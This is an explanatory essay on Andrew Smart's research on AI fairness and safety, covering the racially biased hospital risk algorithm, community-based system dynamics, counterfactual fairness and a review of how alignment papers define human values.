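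An ethics audit could have a similar limit, but the incentives differ because downtime costs Google money, whereas much of the harm from a biased product falls on other people. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for example through regulation. They still consider STPA promising, but do not settle whether it suits systems that learn their behaviour from data, and they warn that companies might mistake a completed analysis for a safe product.

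## Societal context, causes and human values

In his more philosophical work at Google, Smart looks for the causes of harm from AI in societal context, meaning the social causes and conditions around a problem that developers want machine learning to solve. His safety research focuses instead on causes within the companies that build AI. He has done much of the philosophical work with Donald Martin Jr., a technical programme manager who became head of a Google Research team on societal context, and with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both collaborations use the example of an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

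### Cost as a measure of need

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so the hospitals rank patients with a risk score. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared these scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, so Black patients tended to be sicker than White patients with the same score.

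The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year without using race as an input, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The problem was using cost as a measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to reach a doctor, and distrust of the health system. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

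To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of automatic places going to Black patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained new algorithms, which give a better idea of what a developer could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted costs, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions.

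### Mapping feedback with the people affected

*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) traces the hospital error to problem formulation, the step at which a team turns a broad goal into something a model can predict. The designers had assumed that sicker patients spend more on care, whatever their background. Martin, Smart and their co-authors think that Black patients with experience of the health system would probably have spotted the mistake if they had taken part.

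That is plausible, but a health economist might have spotted it too, since researchers had known about the spending gap for at least two decades. The manufacturer also had a reason to predict costs, because the programmes were partly meant to save money. Patients would have needed the power to change that goal as well as a chance to comment on it.

Martin and his co-authors propose that developers and communities work together using system dynamics, a method that the engineer Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s to explain swings in companies' inventories and orders. Its simplest tool is the causal loop diagram, which links quantities with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities rise and fall together, and a minus sign means one falls as the other rises. Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a feedback loop, which either reinforces a change or counteracts it.

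A team could draw the hospital case as two loops. In the first, a reinforcing loop, a patient with poor access to care spends little, gets a low score, misses the programme and so receives less care the next year, which keeps spending low. In the second, which counteracts the first, the programme prevents expensive emergencies, so a patient who gets a place may cost less later and receive a lower score. The diagram does not show which effect is larger, but the team can use it to decide what to measure.

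For calculations, modellers use stocks, which accumulate, and flows, which fill or drain them. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, illustrate this with a lender. The number of borrowers at time t is

O(t) = O₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (r − p − f) ds

where O₀ is the number at the start, r is the rate at which people receive loans, p is the rate at which they pay them off and f is the rate at which they default. The payoff rate p equals O × x / y, where x is the probability of repayment and y is the average length of a loan. With 1,000 borrowers, five-year loans and a repayment probability of 0.8, for example, 160 people a year finish paying. With a probability of 0.6, only 120 do.

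Martin and colleagues simulated 20 years of lending to two groups with these two probabilities. Both groups started with an average credit score of 550. In year 10 the lender either halved the credit score it required or gave people with low scores longer to repay. The two policies earned almost the same profit. Longer loans raised both groups' scores, especially those of the group with the lower repayment probability. After the lender halved the required score, that group fell further behind. Martin and colleagues present this as a harm of the policy, but the scores followed almost the same path when the lender changed nothing, so the simulation shows only that the policy failed to close the gap.

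The comparison also depends on choosing credit scores as the outcome. Longer loans usually cost borrowers more interest, which a credit score does not measure. In community-based system dynamics, the people affected help choose the outcome. They first graph the trend they want and the trend they fear, then propose causes, draw the feedback loops and criticise the simulation. Modellers developed such participatory methods after critics objected that Forrester's model of cities reflected his assumptions and left out residents' experience. The community-based version also teaches participants to build models themselves.

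Health researchers have used the method on problems such as alcohol abuse and mental health care. Neither of the 2020 papers tries it with a community on a machine learning product, so its value for AI is plausible but unproven. Martin and colleagues also leave open how a global company could use the method for all its products. They warn that a precise map of a group's vulnerabilities could help someone exploit them.

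### Supposing that a person had been of another race

When Kasirzadeh wrote her first paper with Smart, she was at the University of Toronto and the Australian National University, where he began his philosophy doctorate three years later. She later joined Google Research as visiting faculty, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists her as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a part-time research scientist at Google DeepMind. She reportedly moved fully to DeepMind in 2026, but this listing doesn't confirm that.

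Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, examine statements such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." This is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had something been different. In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues had used counterfactuals to define fairness. On their definition, a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group:

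P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the prediction, A is a protected attribute such as race, a is the person's actual group, a′ is another group, and X is the rest of the person's record. The arrow means that the modeller sets the attribute to a given value in a causal model and works out the consequences.

Suppose Nora scores 150 on a law school entrance test and, according to the causal model, she lost 5 points because Latina applicants receive worse schooling on average. In the counterfactual world, she scores 155. A predictor that uses the raw score is unfair by this definition because it treats the actual and counterfactual Nora differently, while one that first corrects for the 5 points treats them the same.

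Kasirzadeh and Smart object that the method needs a theory of what race is and that no acceptable theory fits. Racial sceptics deny that races exist, so on their view there is nothing to vary. Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and that the concept of race is worth keeping to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart think that race in this sense arguably cannot be varied for other purposes. They reject the remaining view, that race is a biological trait, as scientifically outdated.

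The step about constructivism is weak. Money is socially constructed too, but it still makes sense to say that a shop would have refused a banknote if the government had withdrawn it. The definition of counterfactual fairness lets test scores and grades change wherever race affects them in the causal model, as in Nora's case, but Kasirzadeh and Smart describe it as holding everything about a person fixed except race.

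Their objection about similarity is stronger. On a standard philosophical account, a counterfactual is true if it holds in the possible worlds most similar to the real one. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" sounds true, but a world in which the button failed would be far more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war. The philosopher David Lewis therefore proposed rules about which similarities matter, such as avoiding large violations of the laws of nature. There are no agreed rules of this kind for society. If being Latina affected where Nora lived, which school she attended and how teachers treated her, a different race might mean a different life. Two modellers could reasonably disagree about how much of her life to change, and so reach opposite conclusions about the same prediction.

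Kusner and colleagues defend their method by arguing that researchers can vary perceived race, whatever race itself may be, for instance by sending employers identical CVs under different names. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race. But the experiment does not need one, because if changing the name changes an employer's answer, that is evidence of discrimination. Such a test would miss the fault in the hospital algorithm, which never received the patient's race. A causal model could catch it by tracing how race affects access to care, and how access affects cost. That is a good reason to keep the method, provided that its users treat the causal model as open to dispute. Smart's work with Martin also relies on disputable causal models and leaves open how to represent race in them.

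Kasirzadeh and Smart set out ten points for designers to settle before using counterfactuals about social categories, but they do not call for a ban. Designers should say what they take race to be, why, and whom they consulted. They should justify their measure of similarity, check whether another method of evaluating the counterfactual changes the answer, and ask what they lose by turning race into a variable. They should also consider whether their choices could harm efforts against racial injustice. Answering these questions would expose hidden assumptions, but Kasirzadeh and Smart do not say which answers should stop a project.

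Many counterfactuals in machine learning raise no such difficulty. If a bank tells Nora that she would have received a loan with an income of 60,000 dollars instead of 40,000, she can understand this without a theory of income. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that such explanations are easy to produce and easy for lay people to follow. They can help an applicant plan for next time but are poor at revealing that the bank used wrong data or made a computing error. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting applicants test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

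### Explaining a model by its surroundings

Three years later, in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that some outputs need a socio-structural explanation, which refers to the social conditions around the model. They borrowed an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. Her original and thoughtful final does not fully explain her grade, because several students might have written one. She got the A because her paper was the best and the teacher allowed only one A.

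In the hospital case, the usual techniques for explaining a model would probably point to the patient's past costs, but they would not show why low costs meant something different for Black patients. Smart and Kasirzadeh explain the difference by a history of exclusion from care and too little investment in health services for Black communities.

Hospitals could correct much of the bias without knowing this history. Obermeyer and colleagues found the error by comparing scores with health records, and reduced it by predicting illness instead of cost. But the history helps in judging the new measure. A patient usually needs to see a doctor before a chronic condition appears in the records, so counting recorded conditions may also understate the needs of people with poor access to care.

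Smart and Kasirzadeh do not offer a way to tell a correct structural explanation from one that merely sounds right. In their invented example about hiring executives, 40 per cent of the female candidates and 10 per cent of the male candidates have career gaps. Smart and Kasirzadeh also fault the model for ignoring where candidates live, but give no evidence that this affects its recommendations. They accept that structural explanations require sociological expertise, which many machine learning practitioners lack, and will not always be useful.

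Also in 2024, Smart, Mel Andrews and Abeba Birhane published a paper on pseudoscience in machine learning. They criticised researchers who use machine learning to revive physiognomy, the discredited practice of inferring people's character from their faces.

### What alignment researchers mean by values

Smart's most direct statement on AI alignment is the August 2026 review he wrote with Birhane and four others. Smart and colleagues ask what researchers mean by "human values" when they try to align AI with them. They consider the question urgent because companies already sell products as value-aligned. They write that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives based on such a claim, which nobody had independently evaluated.

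The team began with four influential "seed" papers and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept the 94 that dealt substantially with value alignment. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defined values and whether it treated them as fixed.

| Finding | Share of papers | Raw agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
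| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximization | 87% | 84% |
| Names no specific group whose values to follow | 91% | 80–87% |
| Describes values "thinly", without their social setting | 66% | 53% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

Utility maximization means choosing the outcome that scores highest on a single scale of value. It is built into reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and software gives each answer a reward score r that fits their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

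The choice of seed papers makes the findings on preferences and utility less surprising. The four papers are mostly about training AI on human preferences, and papers that cite them are likely to use or discuss the same technique. The figures of 82 and 87 per cent therefore describe research that grew out of this technique, not alignment research in general. The sample also ends more than a year and a half before the review appeared.

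The annotations are less reliable than the text suggests. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85 per cent, but the 15 rows of their table average 70 per cent. The results on thin and static values deserve little weight. The main findings come from rows with higher agreement, though some of that agreement could be chance. Two annotators who each answered "no" at random for 79 per cent of papers would agree 67 per cent of the time, and the team agreed only 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines values.

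Smart and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small for such a large field and do not claim it is complete. They also say that their questions are hard to reduce to two or three possible answers, and that they left some disagreements between annotators unresolved. But even if the true share of papers that leave values undefined were well below 79 per cent, it would still be high for a field that names values as its goal.

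Alignment researchers still have a practical case for using preferences. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define. In one of the seed papers, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, without defining a good backflip. Jan Leike and colleagues, whom the review quotes, describe their approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", since different people could supply different feedback. Collin Burns and colleagues assume that researchers can prevent catastrophic behaviour without first settling hard philosophical questions about values. An engineer can also treat preferences as evidence of what people value without believing the two are identical. Smart and colleagues overlook this possibility when they write that preference methods commit their users to seeing values as individual, rational and static.

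The practical case is strongest where people mostly agree, as they do about backflips. But if 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer to a moral question and 40 per cent prefer another, a single reward score puts the majority's answer slightly ahead, and a chatbot that only maximises the score will give that answer every time. The choice of raters then matters a great deal. Long Ouyang and colleagues admitted in another seed paper that their model followed the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". Yet only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters.

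As an alternative, Smart and colleagues recommend anthropology, which studies what people value within a particular way of life. They also want researchers to inspect the conversations in preference datasets, because they consider many of these conversations nonsensical. Any laboratory could take this modest step now. The anthropological proposal is much less developed, because they do not explain how a developer would use a rich description of a community's values to train a model, or what the model should do when two communities disagree.
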